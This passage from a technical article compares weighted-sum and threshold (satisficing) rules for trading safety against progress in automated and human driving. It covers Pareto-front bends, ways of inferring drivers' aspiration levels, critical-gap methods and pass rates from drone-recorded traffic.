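A threshold doesn't help if the designer measures the wrong things. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of the results. One of the 13 is Li and Czarnecki's 2019 paper on urban driving, which ranks its objectives. Its method penalises a car for delaying at a stop sign when it has the right of way, even if the delay would be prudent.

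### An action that no weights choose

Better prices cannot solve every problem with a weighted sum. Suppose a driver at a junction has three options:

| Action | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: edge forward | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C: cut in front of the other car | −0.5 | 1 |

B is a reasonable compromise, and it is Pareto-efficient, since A has less progress and C is less safe. With a safety weight of w, the three totals are

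- A: 0.9w
- B: 0.4w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.1w
- C: −0.5w + (1 − w) = 1 − 1.5w

B scores at least as high as A only if 0.3 + 0.1w ≥ 0.9w, so w must be at most 0.375. B scores at least as high as C only if 0.3 + 0.1w ≥ 1 − 1.5w, so w must be at least 0.4375. No weight satisfies both conditions, so as the safety weight rises, the driver switches from C straight to A at about 0.417 and never chooses B.

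Under the clipped comparison with a level of 0.3, A and B are both safe enough, but C is not. B makes more progress than A, so the driver edges forward.

Plotting the actions with safety on the horizontal axis and progress on the vertical axis shows why a weighted sum cannot select B. At a safety of 0.4, the straight line from A to C is at a progress of 0.357, and B is below it at 0.3. Using a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line, with a slope set by the weights, toward higher safety and progress and picking the last point it touches. Whatever the slope, that point is A or C.

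Points on the line from A to C represent drivers who sometimes wait and sometimes cut in. A driver who waited 64% of the time and cut in 36% of the time would average a safety of 0.4 and a progress of 0.357, which is better than B. A weighted sum therefore always ranks this mixture above B. Most people would disagree with that ranking, because the extra room left when the driver waits doesn't help the person who gets cut off when the driver doesn't.

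The same thing can happen with any number of actions. The set of Pareto-efficient actions is called the *Pareto front*. Where the front bends inwards, as it does at B, it is non-convex, and no weights can select the actions in the bend. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, state that, for a robot's possible paths, a weighted sum can find exactly those efficient paths that lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. With two objectives, a threshold can select any efficient action by setting γ to that action's own safety. Every other action that is at least as safe then makes less progress, since otherwise the chosen action would not be efficient.

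### How often the bend matters

Obstacles are likely to make the front bend inwards. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) explains that this can happen when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because its closeness to the obstacle is then no longer a convex function of its path. On a simple problem with two obstacles, the weighted sum produced only 9 distinct paths from 200 random sets of weights. In a simulation of an automated car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, scored on the automated car's heading, lane position, speed and distance from the other car, the weighted sum found 22 distinct solutions.

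For comparison, Wilde and colleagues used a *weighted maximum*, which scores an action only by its worst weighted shortfall and can reach every efficient action. With it, they found 17 paths around the obstacles and 29 solutions on the road. The largest gap in the weighted sum's set of road solutions was also almost twice as wide as the weighted maximum's. But the two methods were almost equal on the road in the share of possible outcomes that at least one solution improves on, at 95% and 97%. The missing solutions would matter most to a designer who wanted a compromise that falls in the gap.

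Well before automated cars were common, engineers disagreed about whether non-convexity was a practical problem for weighted sums. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) quotes Mitchell and Sastry, who admitted that a weighted sum could miss a feasible path but wrote that non-convexity "has not been a problem" in their experiments. The 2009 paper points to non-convex parts of the Pareto front in a test problem that Mitchell and Sastry had introduced themselves. Whether such parts matter depends on the road layout and the choice of scales, so a designer has to check for them.

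A bend in the trade-off curve is a reason not to add the objectives, but a designer can accept that and use a weighted maximum instead of a threshold. This method measures how far each action falls short of a perfect 1 on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and chooses the action whose largest result is smallest. A falls short by 0.1 on safety and 1 on progress, B by 0.6 and 0.7, and C by 1.5 and 0. With equal weights, B wins. But with weights of 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for progress, C wins, so a weighted maximum can still choose a dangerous action for the sake of progress.

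### What a threshold gets wrong

A threshold implies prices too, and they jump from infinite below the level to zero above it. Both extremes lead to choices that look foolish when the level is 0.4:

| Choice | Clipped comparison | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.39, 0.9) or (0.41, 0.05) | (0.41, 0.05) | (0.39, 0.9), by 0.645 to 0.23 |
| (0.41, 0.51) or (0.95, 0.50) | (0.41, 0.51) | (0.95, 0.50), by 0.725 to 0.46 |

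Each pair lists safety first, then progress. On the illustrative curve, the driver in the top row gives up 85 metres of progress to gain 8 centimetres of room, while the driver in the bottom row gives up 4 metres of room to gain 1 metre of progress.

The abrupt change at the safety aspiration level is especially awkward for a vehicle because its sensors are imperfect. If its estimate of the gap varies by 10 centimetres from one moment to the next, an action can pass, fail and pass again while nothing on the road has changed, and the vehicle may keep switching between actions. A weighted sum can also cause switching, but only when the actions' totals are nearly equal, so each switch makes almost no difference to the total.

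Ignoring differences in safety above the level can lead to an inefficient choice. If two safe actions make exactly the same progress, the clipped comparison treats them as equal, even if one leaves far more room. The designer can break such ties in favour of the safer action, but this does not help in the bottom row of the table, where a one-metre difference in progress prevents a tie.

When no action reaches the safety level γ, the clipped comparison works like the strict order and is too cautious. To reduce this strictness, a 2026 paper by Abouelazm and colleagues treats actions as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance. Changing γ doesn't remove these problems. If γ is raised, extra safety is ignored for fewer actions, but progress is ignored for more.

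### The case for weights

A weighted sum changes its ranking gradually as the scores change, and extra safety raises an action's score however safe the action already is. This suits a car on a quiet road, where every sensible option is above any minimum safety level and the only remaining choice is how much time to give up for another metre of clearance.

A weighted sum is also easier to compute. Ordinary planning and learning methods work with a single number that can be added up over time, and a weighted sum provides one. Tercan and Prabhu name this as its main benefit. Kalavadia and colleagues note that, on a road map divided into discrete steps, a weighted sum can be minimised in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the map. Minimising the weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means that no known method handles every large case efficiently. They also prove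 that, with two objectives, minimising the sum instead gives a worst weighted shortfall at most twice the best achievable one.

In some problems, weights can even reproduce a strict priority order. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) studies which weights make a vehicle planner reach the same answer as ranking its rules by priority, when the planning problem is convex. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, caution that such weights exist only under special assumptions, such as linear or convex objectives, or rules that a plan can only pass or fail.

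The best argument for weights may be that they make the trade-off explicit. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring every objective in money, so that the designer needs no further weights. Governments already do this for risks to life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and uses that figure to compare the cost of safety measures with the deaths they prevent. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a turn that saves ten seconds is worth less than six cents. That justifies an added risk of death of at most about 1 in 200 million, before counting injuries and damage. A car using these prices would be far more careful than one using the rewards in Knox's sample, and anyone who disagreed with the prices could say which one was wrong.

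This accounting resolves much of the complaint about exchange rates. But it requires the vehicle to estimate the risk of each manoeuvre to within a few parts in a billion, and a small error could change the decision. Checking whether a gap meets a required 6.5 metres is much easier.

### The case for a threshold

A threshold ensures that an unsafe action is never chosen for its progress while a safe one is available, even if nobody anticipated the unsafe action. A designer using a weighted sum can get the same result for a known list of actions by making the safety weight large enough, but a new unsafe action with more progress or a smaller shortfall in safety can still outscore a safe one.

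The aspiration level is also easier to interpret than a weight, because the designer can convert it to metres or seconds, whereas a safety weight of 0.4 has no clear meaning until somebody specifies the scale of every other objective. Halder and colleagues note that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need rescaling before anyone can tune them. The advantage of using levels shrinks as the number of objectives grows, because every objective except the last needs its own level. For this reason, Abouelazm and colleagues criticize thresholds in their 2024 review for needing manual tuning, just as weights do.

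A threshold uses progress only to rank actions, so the units of progress don't matter. In the earlier example, the driver can turn in front of an accelerating car (safety −0.9, progress 1) or wait (safety 0.5, progress 0.1). With equal weights, waiting wins by 0.3 to 0.05. If progress is measured in units of 50 metres instead of 100, without a cap, turning scores 2 for progress and waiting scores 0.2. Turning then wins by 0.55 to 0.35, so the change of unit alone makes the driver choose the dangerous action. Under the clipped comparison, the driver waits in both cases. The result for the roundabout reward has a similar cause. The car was rewarded for its speed ten times a second, so shorter time steps would have made the collision penalty even smaller relative to the total reward for speed.

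Some experimental evidence favours ranking objectives over tuning weights, but it comes from a small robot and may not carry over to trained driving programs. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested both methods on a navigation robot that was supposed to stay off the grass. With a weighted sum, tuned by searching 12 combinations of weight and step size, the robot succeeded in 51 of 60 runs on average and drove 6.6 metres on lawn. With ranked preferences, it succeeded in 56 runs and drove 2.6 metres on lawn, but staying off the grass made it drive further overall, 37 metres against 27.5.

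### Letting the weights vary

One defense of weighted sums is that the weights can change with the situation. A car could weigh safety heavily near a school and less heavily on an empty road. The best evidence for adaptive weights comes from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), which compares them with seven fixed settings in simulated encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. Equal weights led to collisions in 18.4% of cases, and a safety weight of 0.6 reduced this to 12.1%. Adaptive weights had the lowest collision rate of all, 8.3%, and the agents also reached their goals most often. The simulation was meant to reproduce realistic encounters, including dangerous ones, so 8.3% is not an estimate of how often a real vehicle would crash.

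If the weights vary with the situation, the vehicle can fail by misjudging the situation. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the weights from a verbal description of the traffic. When the description specified a clear and safe gap, the car merged cautiously but was slow to regain speed. When the traffic was described as having no risk of collision, the car gave risk too little weight before it had finished merging, and it crashed. The car did well when it switched between the two behaviours at the right time. A threshold needs less adjustment if a suitable level changes less between situations, and Sarkar and colleagues did find that drivers' estimated levels varied with speed less often than their estimated weights did.

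More fundamentally, changing the weights between situations doesn't help a driver who faces A, B and C to choose B. The driver still needs a single set of weights within that situation, and no set makes B the best option.

The reply works better if the weight can depend on how safe the action itself is. If a designer multiplies any shortfall in safety below 0.4 by five, A and B keep their safety scores of 0.9 and 0.4, while C drops from −0.5 to −4.1. B then scores highest for any safety weight between about 0.135 and 0.375. With a weight of 0.3, this scoring also avoids both of the threshold's foolish choices, since it accepts (0.39, 0.9) and ranks (0.95, 0.50) above (0.41, 0.51).

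Such a score is a weighted sum with a safety scale that bends at the level, and it behaves much like a softened threshold. It also limits how much safety can be traded for progress. With a safety weight of 0.3 and losses below the level counted five times, the chosen action can fall at most 0.47 below the level, provided some other action reaches it. Counting those losses fifty times reduces the limit to 0.047. As the multiplier grows, the rule approaches the threshold and the jump returns. The designer also has to choose a level, a weight and a multiplier instead of a single number.

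### Mixing the two

Designers often combine the rules, most simply by using γ to remove unsafe actions and a weighted sum to rank the rest. With γ = 0.3, this combination removes C, and any safety weight below 0.375 then selects B. With γ = 0.4 and equal weights, it correctly ranks (0.95, 0.50) above (0.41, 0.51). The choice can still change abruptly when an action's safety value crosses γ.

Several recent systems look like this combination but still put a finite price on danger:

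- *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) lets passengers adjust the weights on comfort and speed while the weights on avoiding collisions and staying on the road stay fixed. This stops a hurried passenger from lowering the price of a collision, as the "aggressive" setting in *EvaDrive* (2025) does by cutting the weight on avoiding collisions to 0.1 and raising the weight on progress to 0.4. But a fixed weight is still a price.
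- *Drive My Way* (2026) gives its safety reward only if the time to a possible collision is above a minimum. It then adds that reward to the rewards for efficiency and comfort, so enough of those can make up for missing the minimum, unless the safety weight exceeds everything they could contribute.
- *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a score of −5 to any short stretch of driving that includes a collision, however much progress the car made. This works like a threshold when the outcome is certain. When it isn't, averaging brings the exchange rate back. If a fast manoeuvre scored 4 when it succeeded and a slow, safe one scored 2, the average would favour the fast one up to a 22% chance of a crash.

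A designer who wants a real minimum therefore has to apply it before adding anything up, and has to apply it to the chance of falling short when outcomes are uncertain. Which rule to use depends on the decision:

| Situation | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every objective has a credible value in money, and the risk estimates are reliable | Fixed weighted sum | The prices are open to challenge, and extra safety always counts |
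| All available actions are well above any sensible minimum | Fixed weighted sum | A threshold would ignore the remaining differences in safety |
| The planner needs a standard solver and the problem is convex | Fixed weighted sum, after checking that the weights give the intended priority | It is quick to compute, and the front has no bends that hide a compromise |
| Some actions are unacceptable however much time they save | Threshold | Progress cannot buy them while a safe action exists |
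| The good compromise lies in a bend of the Pareto front | Threshold | No fixed weights select it |
| The scale for progress is arbitrary or may change | Threshold | Only the order of the actions on progress matters |
| Many actions fall close to the level, and measurements are noisy | Weighted sum with a much higher price below the level | A small error no longer causes a large change in behaviour |
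| The vehicle needs a minimum and should also value extra safety | Threshold first, then a weighted sum of the actions that pass | The minimum holds, and more room still earns credit |

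## Estimating an aspiration level from observed choices

A designer can choose γ for a vehicle, but researchers have to infer a human driver's γ from what the driver does, and so does an automated vehicle that meets the driver at a junction. They see only one action at a time, such as a car waiting, and not which action the driver would have taken next or how close the decision was.

Other fields usually infer preferences from more data. In operations research, for example, *preference disaggregation* searches for the weights that best reproduce a person's ranking of several options. A full ranking of ten options gives 45 pairwise comparisons, but a single choice gives only nine because it doesn't show how the rejected options compare with each other. Sarkar and colleagues had only single choices. They took the safety and progress utilities as given and estimated how the driver combined them.

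A value of γ is *rationalisable* if it makes the observed action optimal under an assumed reasoning model, even if another action scores equally well. The same definition applies to a safety weight. Under Nash equilibrium, a researcher can check each driver separately, holding the other driver's observed action fixed.

### Cutting the scale into intervals

γ can be any number from −1 to 1, so a researcher can't test every value. Sarkar and colleagues reduce the problem to a handful of tests:

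1. List the safety and progress utilities of every action open to the driver, given what the other driver did.
2. Cut the range from −1 to 1 at each of the safety utilities.
3. Pick any one value of γ from each interval.
4. Score every action with that value, using the switch formula (safety if it is at most γ, progress otherwise).
5. Keep the whole interval if the observed action has the highest score or ties for it, and discard the interval if not.

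The intervals that remain contain all the rationalisable levels and no others.

One test per interval is enough because γ only determines whether the switch formula scores an action on its safety or its progress. That changes only when γ passes the action's own safety utility, and the cuts are at exactly those points. Between two neighbouring cuts, an action whose safety utility is at or below the lower cut is scored on safety for every γ. Any other action has a safety utility at or above the upper cut, so it is scored on progress. No score changes inside the interval, so the ranking can't change, which is the paper's main theorem.

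Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, because an action with safety exactly γ still gets its safety as its score. The last interval also includes 1. The method works for the clipped comparison too, but each interval then includes its upper end instead of its lower end, because an action with safety exactly γ meets the aspiration level.

With n actions there are at most n + 1 intervals, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of actions.

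### The right turn again

Suppose the oncoming car speeds up. Waiting now has safety 0.5 and progress 0.1, and turning has safety −0.9 and progress 1, so the cuts are at −0.9 and 0.5. In the table, a square bracket includes the end point and a round bracket excludes it.

| Interval for γ | Score, wait | Score, turn | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.9) | 0.1 | 1 | turn |
| [−0.9, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.9 | wait |
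| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | −0.9 | wait |

If the driver waits, γ could be anywhere in [−0.9, 1], which is 95% of the scale. On the illustrative safety curve (d* of 5 metres, σ of 2 metres), a safety of −0.9 is a gap of about 35 centimetres. Waiting therefore shows only that the driver wants at least that much room, as nearly everybody does. If the driver turns, γ must be in [−1, −0.9), which is a precise estimate, but few drivers will turn.

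A choice is most informative when reasonable drivers would disagree about it, or when the driver picks a compromise. In the earlier example, the driver could wait (safety 0.9, progress 0), edge forward (0.4, 0.3) or cut in (−0.5, 1). If the driver edges forward, no safety weight can explain the choice, but the clipped comparison puts γ above −0.5, because otherwise the driver would have cut in, and at most 0.4, because otherwise the driver would have waited. The switch formula's flaw widens this range to [−0.5, 0.9).

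### Drivers who hold no belief about the other car

A maxmax or maxmin driver considers what could happen under each of the other driver's actions, so the researcher has to cut the scale at every safety utility the driver has in the game table. For the right turn, this adds the two outcomes in which the oncoming car slows down. In those outcomes, waiting has safety 0.8 and progress 0.1, and turning has safety 0.2 and a progress value printed as −0.5. Each cell below gives the score if the oncoming car speeds up, followed by the score if it slows down.

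| Interval for γ | Scores, wait | Scores, turn | Maxmax | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.9) | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, −0.5 | turn | wait |
| [−0.9, 0.2) | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.9, −0.5 | wait | wait |
| [0.2, 0.5) | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.9, 0.2 | turn | wait |
| [0.5, 0.8) | 0.5, 0.1 | −0.9, 0.2 | wait | wait |
| [0.8, 1] | 0.5, 0.8 | −0.9, 0.2 | wait | wait |

If a maxmax driver waits, γ lies in [−0.9, 0.2) or in [0.5, 1]. The gap between these intervals comes from the flaw in the switch formula and disappears with the clipped comparison.

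For a maxmin driver, waiting is optimal at every aspiration level γ, so observing it doesn't narrow down γ. Turning isn't optimal at any level, so a single observed turn rules out the maxmin model for that driver.

Both results depend on the value −0.5, which is doubtful. If the value were 1 instead, a maxmax driver who waits must have a γ of at least 0.5, and a maxmin driver who waits must have a γ of at least −0.9.

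For a maxmax or maxmin driver, the number of tests grows with the size of the game table, which has A^N cells if each of N drivers has A actions. If each driver has ten actions, a maxmax or maxmin driver needs up to 101 tests with two drivers on the road and up to 100,001 with five. A best-response driver needs at most 11, however many other drivers are present.

### Estimating weights from the same choice

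The fixed weighted sum has a rationalisable range as well. Let w again be the safety weight. For a driver who waits while the oncoming car speeds up, waiting must score at least as high as turning:

0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + 1(1 − w)

This simplifies to 2.3w ≥ 0.9, so w is at least 0.9 / 2.3, or about 0.39. Any weight from 0.39 to 1 explains the wait, and a weight of 0.39 or less would explain the turn.

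To get a single number, Sarkar and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted total subject to linear conditions. Among the weights that explain the choice, it returns those that give the chosen action the highest total. For waiting, that total is 0.1 + 0.4w. It rises with w all the way, so the program returns a safety weight of 1. For turning, the total is 1 − 1.9w, and the program returns 0. (The program as printed doesn't require the weights to be non-negative. Without that condition, the total for waiting has no maximum, because w can rise past 1 indefinitely while the progress weight turns negative.)

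With two objectives, the total is a straight line in w, so the program returns one end of the allowed range unless the line is flat. It returns the upper end if the chosen action has more safety than progress and the lower end if it has less, which can be misleading. Suppose the oncoming car is far away, turning has safety 0.88 and progress 0.5, and waiting has safety 0.9 and progress 0.1. If the driver turns, any w up to 0.4 / 0.42, or about 0.95, explains the choice. Turning has more safety than progress, so the program returns 0.95, a very high safety weight for a driver who gave up safety for progress.

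Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that any other weights in the range would explain the choice equally well. They use an end of the range for the weights but plot the centre for γ. Using the centre for the weights too would give 0.70 for the driver who waits in front of the accelerating car and 0.20 for one who turns, instead of 1 and 0. They report weights bunched towards the ends of the scale and levels near the middle, but at least part of that contrast comes from this difference in method.

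For maxmax and maxmin drivers, the conditions on the weights are no longer linear, because the best or worst outcome of an action can change as the weights change. Sarkar and colleagues solve this version approximately with a trust-region method, which improves a guess in small steps. The right turn is simple enough to solve by hand. A maxmax driver who waits has a safety weight of at least 0.9 / 2.6, or about 0.35, and a maxmin driver who waits could have any weight.

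### Narrowing the range with repeated choices

Each further choice by the same driver adds a condition, and the remaining levels are those that satisfy every condition. Sarkar and colleagues work this out in their earlier paper for two simple kinds of driver. The accommodating driver, described earlier, proceeds only when no way of waiting is safe enough, while the non-accommodating driver waits only when no way of proceeding is safe enough. The paper assumes that γ stays constant during an encounter.

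As an example, take a driver who has stopped partway into a junction and decides three times whether to go:

| Moment | Safety of the safest way to wait | Safety of the safest way to proceed | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | wait |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | wait |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | proceed |

If the driver is non-accommodating, waiting at moments 1 and 2 means that neither −0.3 nor 0.1 was safe enough to proceed. γ is therefore at least 0.1. Proceeding at moment 3 means that 0.6 was safe enough, so γ is below 0.6. On the illustrative curve, this driver wants a gap of somewhere between 5.4 and 7.4 metres. In general, for a non-accommodating driver,

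highest proceeding safety the driver refused ≤ γ < lowest proceeding safety the driver accepted

For an accommodating driver, the safety of waiting is what counts. The driver waited at 0.9 and 0.7, so γ is at most 0.7. The driver gave up waiting at 0.3, so γ is above 0.3. In general,

highest waiting safety at which the driver proceeded < γ ≤ lowest waiting safety at which the driver waited

The published bounds for non-accommodating drivers agree with this derivation, but those for accommodating drivers appear to be reversed. By the paper's verbal definition, an accommodating driver waits if at least one way of waiting is safe enough, but the printed condition is that the safety of the safest way of waiting is at or below γ. Applied to the table, the printed bounds would require γ to be both at least 0.9 and below 0.3, which is impossible. The bounds given here follow the verbal definition.

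The ranges (0.3, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.6) overlap, but they come from different columns of the table. If the driver uses the clipped comparison, the choices show only that γ is above 0.1. Proceeding at moment 3 is both safer and faster, so that choice is consistent with any level.

How quickly the range narrows depends on which gaps the driver meets. If γ and the safety of each gap are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the expected width of the range after n accept-or-refuse choices is 4 / (n + 2). That is 0.8 after three choices, 0.33 after ten and 0.1 after 38. A drone above one junction films most drivers only once. An automated vehicle has even less time, because the six-second horizon that Sarkar and colleagues use allows only three choices at two-second steps.

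A driver whose choices imply a γ between 0.1 and 0.4 would also match none of the five levels that Sarkar and colleagues tested, although many levels in that range would fit.

### Critical gaps in traffic engineering

Traffic engineers estimated a similar threshold, the *critical gap*, long before anyone applied satisficing to automated driving. It is the shortest gap in traffic, usually measured in seconds, that a driver will accept. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), the usual values at junctions with stop signs are about 6 seconds for crossing a road and 4 seconds for merging onto it. In traffic moving at 50 km/h, those gaps are about 83 and 56 metres long.

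Estimating a critical gap works like estimating the aspiration level of a non-accommodating driver. If a driver refuses gaps of 3, 5 and 4 seconds and then takes one of 7, the critical gap is between 5 and 7 seconds. A standard method named after the engineer Troutbeck extends this to a population by assuming a shape for the distribution of critical gaps. If F(x) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is at most x, and a driver's longest refused gap was r seconds and accepted gap was a seconds, the probability that the driver's critical gap lies in that range is F(a) − F(r). The method multiplies these probabilities across drivers and finds the mean and spread that maximize the product.

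Researchers could treat ranges of γ in the same way, which would be better than averaging their centres. Under almost any plausible distribution, the probability that a driver who waits in front of the accelerating car has a γ in [−0.9, 1] is close to 1. Such a driver hardly affects the product, which is appropriate because the choice reveals so little. Averaging the centres would treat this driver's γ as if it were known to be 0.05.

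The engineers' experience is also a reason not to pool all the decisions in a recording. Suppose half of drivers are bold and accept any gap of at least 4 seconds, while the other half are cautious and insist on at least 8. Suppose also that 90% of gaps last 6 seconds and the rest last 10. A bold driver takes the first gap that comes, but a cautious driver refuses nine 6-second gaps on average before leaving. Drivers in the recording would then accept only one in eleven of the 6-second gaps they met, although half of all drivers would accept one. Counting every two-second step as a separate decision would exaggerate caution in the same way.

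Critical gaps have some advantages over γ. They are measured in seconds, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a safety curve first. Drivers also encounter gaps one at a time, so the researcher knows which ones they rejected and in what order. But a critical gap covers only the choice between going and waiting, while γ can rank any number of paths.

A driver who weighs safety against progress can also have a safety threshold, so observing one doesn't show that the driver is satisficing. Suppose a driver weights safety and progress equally, and waiting has a safety of 0.9. If turning adds 0.5 to progress, this driver turns whenever the turn's safety is at least 0.4, just as a satisficing driver with γ = 0.4 would. The two behave differently only when the gain in progress changes. If it rises to 0.8, the weighted-sum driver accepts a turn with a safety of 0.1, while the satisficing driver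 still requires at least 0.4. To tell the rules apart, a study therefore needs situations in which the progress at stake varies.

### Aspiration levels in the laboratory

Economists have estimated aspiration levels under much better conditions than those at a junction. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin had students choose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. The students could change their selection at any time, and they received the sum they had selected at a random moment. They therefore had reason to switch as soon as they found a better option, which let the researchers follow the search. Most students worked through the options one by one and stopped once they found one above a certain value. That value was higher when there were more options or longer calculations.

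The final choices alone would not have been enough to estimate the aspiration level. Caplin and colleagues point out that satisficing makes testable predictions about final choices only if people always search in the same order. Even then, someone who takes the first good enough option on a fixed list makes the same choices as someone who ranks the good enough options in list order and takes the best. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) cites the general result that satisficing over a set of options is indistinguishable from maximising a preference, whatever the threshold.

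Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus show in *A simple satisficing model* how much a person's choice depends on the order in which they look at the options. In their model, an option with measured utility v is satisfactory with probability 1 / (1 + exp(τ − v)), where τ is the threshold to be estimated, and the person takes the first satisfactory option. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 of being satisfactory. If the person looks at them in that order, the chance of choosing the third is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%. If the order is reversed, the chance of choosing that same option is 80%. A researcher who assumes the wrong order will therefore get the wrong threshold. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) shows that when the order is unknown, choices only partly identify the distribution of thresholds in a population.

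The driving rule avoids much of this difficulty, because a driver who picks the safe action with the most progress will pick the same one regardless of the order in which they consider the actions. The order does matter if drivers take the first safe action that comes to mind, as Simon's theory would suggest.

Researchers can also ask people for their aspiration levels instead of inferring them. In *When and how to satisfice*, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) gave 48 people 100 problems each, with hidden payoffs between 1 and 100. For a small fee, a participant could enter an aspiration level and learn whether any payoff reached it. A theory by the economist Charles Manski predicts that people will choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest payoffs still possible. The participants' levels were close to this midpoint but somewhat higher. At the start of a problem, when the midpoint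 is 50.5, the fitted equation gives about 59. Their levels also changed as they learned more about the payoffs, whereas the estimates for drivers assume a constant γ.

### How the estimates go wrong

The centre of a wide range is a poor summary of it. If a choice excludes no level of γ, the centre of its range is 0, so an average near 0 may mean that the drivers are moderate or that their choices were uninformative. When the range has two parts, the centre can be a level that the choice excludes. For example, a maxmax driver who turns in the right-turn example has a γ in [−1, −0.9) or [0.2, 0.5), but the centre of the whole span is −0.25, which is in neither part. Reporting the ranges instead of their centres avoids both problems.

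A wrong reasoning model is worse, because it can produce a narrow range in the wrong place. Suppose a driver turns because they expect the oncoming car to slow down, which would make the turn's safety 0.2. The other car speeds up instead, and the safety is −0.9. A researcher who assumes the driver chose the best response to what the other car actually did concludes that γ is below −0.9. But if the driver misjudged the other car, γ could be anything below 0.2. Real estimates also vary widely with the reasoning model. For left turns at one Canadian junction, the earlier paper by Sarkar and colleagues reports an average γ of 0.82 if drivers are assumed to be accommodating and −0.84 under an equilibrium model, though each average covers only the turns its model could explain.

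Knowing people's aspiration levels exactly would not settle how they reason. Permana (2019), in *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion*, reanalysed the levels that the 48 participants entered. A model in which people maximise expected utility and are somewhat risk-seeking fits those levels better than Manski's midpoint rule.

Drivers also care about things that the two utilities leave out. Suppose a turn has safety 0.8 and would save time, but a sign forbids it and the driver waits. Without a utility for obeying the law, the clipped comparison gives an estimate of γ above 0.8, which makes an ordinary driver look extremely cautious. Safety may also depend on more than the gap in metres. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,000 lane changes in which the median accepted gap was about 8 metres but depended strongly on the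 cars' relative speed. The 2026 paper itself compares 706 cut-ins in front of an automated vehicle with 3,172 in front of a human driver, and finds that drivers accept different gaps in the two cases. A level estimated from encounters between humans may therefore not apply when the other vehicle is automated.

The driver may also misjudge the gap. On the illustrative curve, a driver who takes a gap of 5 metres has accepted a safety of 0, so the researcher concludes that γ is below 0. But if the driver thought the gap was 7 metres, they believed they were accepting a safety of 0.52, and their γ could be as high as 0.52. This error has little effect on predictions of what the driver will do, as long as the driver keeps making the same mistake, but it is a serious problem for a designer who wants to know how much room people consider safe.

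A related problem is that the researcher draws up the list of actions, which may include some the driver never considered. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, generate the possible paths by computer and match the driver's real path to the closest one in length. In the earlier example, the driver's edging forward implied that γ was between −0.5 and 0.4, but the lower limit assumes that the driver considered cutting in and rejected it. If the driver never thought of cutting in, γ could be any value up to 0.4.

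Finally, there may be no single level that fits all of a driver's choices. Suppose a non-accommodating driver refuses to proceed at safety levels of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, but proceeds at 0.2 and 0.6. The refusal at 0.5 requires γ to be at least 0.5, while the acceptance at 0.2 requires it to be below 0.2. The driver may have grown impatient in between, in which case γ actually fell. Sarkar and colleagues had this kind of trouble with left-turning drivers who crept forward while they waited.

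One response is to find the largest set of choices that a single level can explain. Caplin and colleagues use a measure of this type, the Houtman-Maks index, to check whether students only ever switched to better options. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine switches out of ten were to a better option. The index for the five driving choices is 0.8, because dropping one choice makes the other four consistent. But the estimate of γ depends on which choice is dropped. Dropping the refusal at 0.5 puts γ in [0.1, 0.2), while dropping the acceptance at 0.2 puts it in [0.5, 0.6).

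Another response is to allow for errors by letting the probability of proceeding rise smoothly as the action's safety, s, passes γ. If that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − γ))), the best estimate of γ for the same five choices is about 0.35, which lies between the two ranges. Used as a strict threshold, 0.35 mispredicts two of the five choices, while a level from either range mispredicts only one.

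## What recorded human driving shows about the two rules

The fullest comparison of weights and thresholds as descriptions of real drivers uses drone recordings of traffic. In their 2023 study, Sarkar and colleagues turned the recordings into 4,396 games, each built around a driver who was about to enter a conflict with somebody else:

- 1,667 games at a busy four-way intersection with traffic lights, where the driver turns left or right across another vehicle's path
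- 2,441 games at a roundabout, where the driver decides whether to enter
- 288 games at a crosswalk, where the driver decides whether to wait for pedestrians

For each game, they checked whether any weights, or any γ under the switch formula, would make the driver's action optimal. The share of games with at least one such value is the *pass rate*:

| Rule and reasoning model | Intersection | Roundabout | Crosswalk |
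|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, all three reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold, best response | 68% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Threshold, maxmax | 72.2% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Threshold, maxmin | 72.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

### A rule that explains every choice

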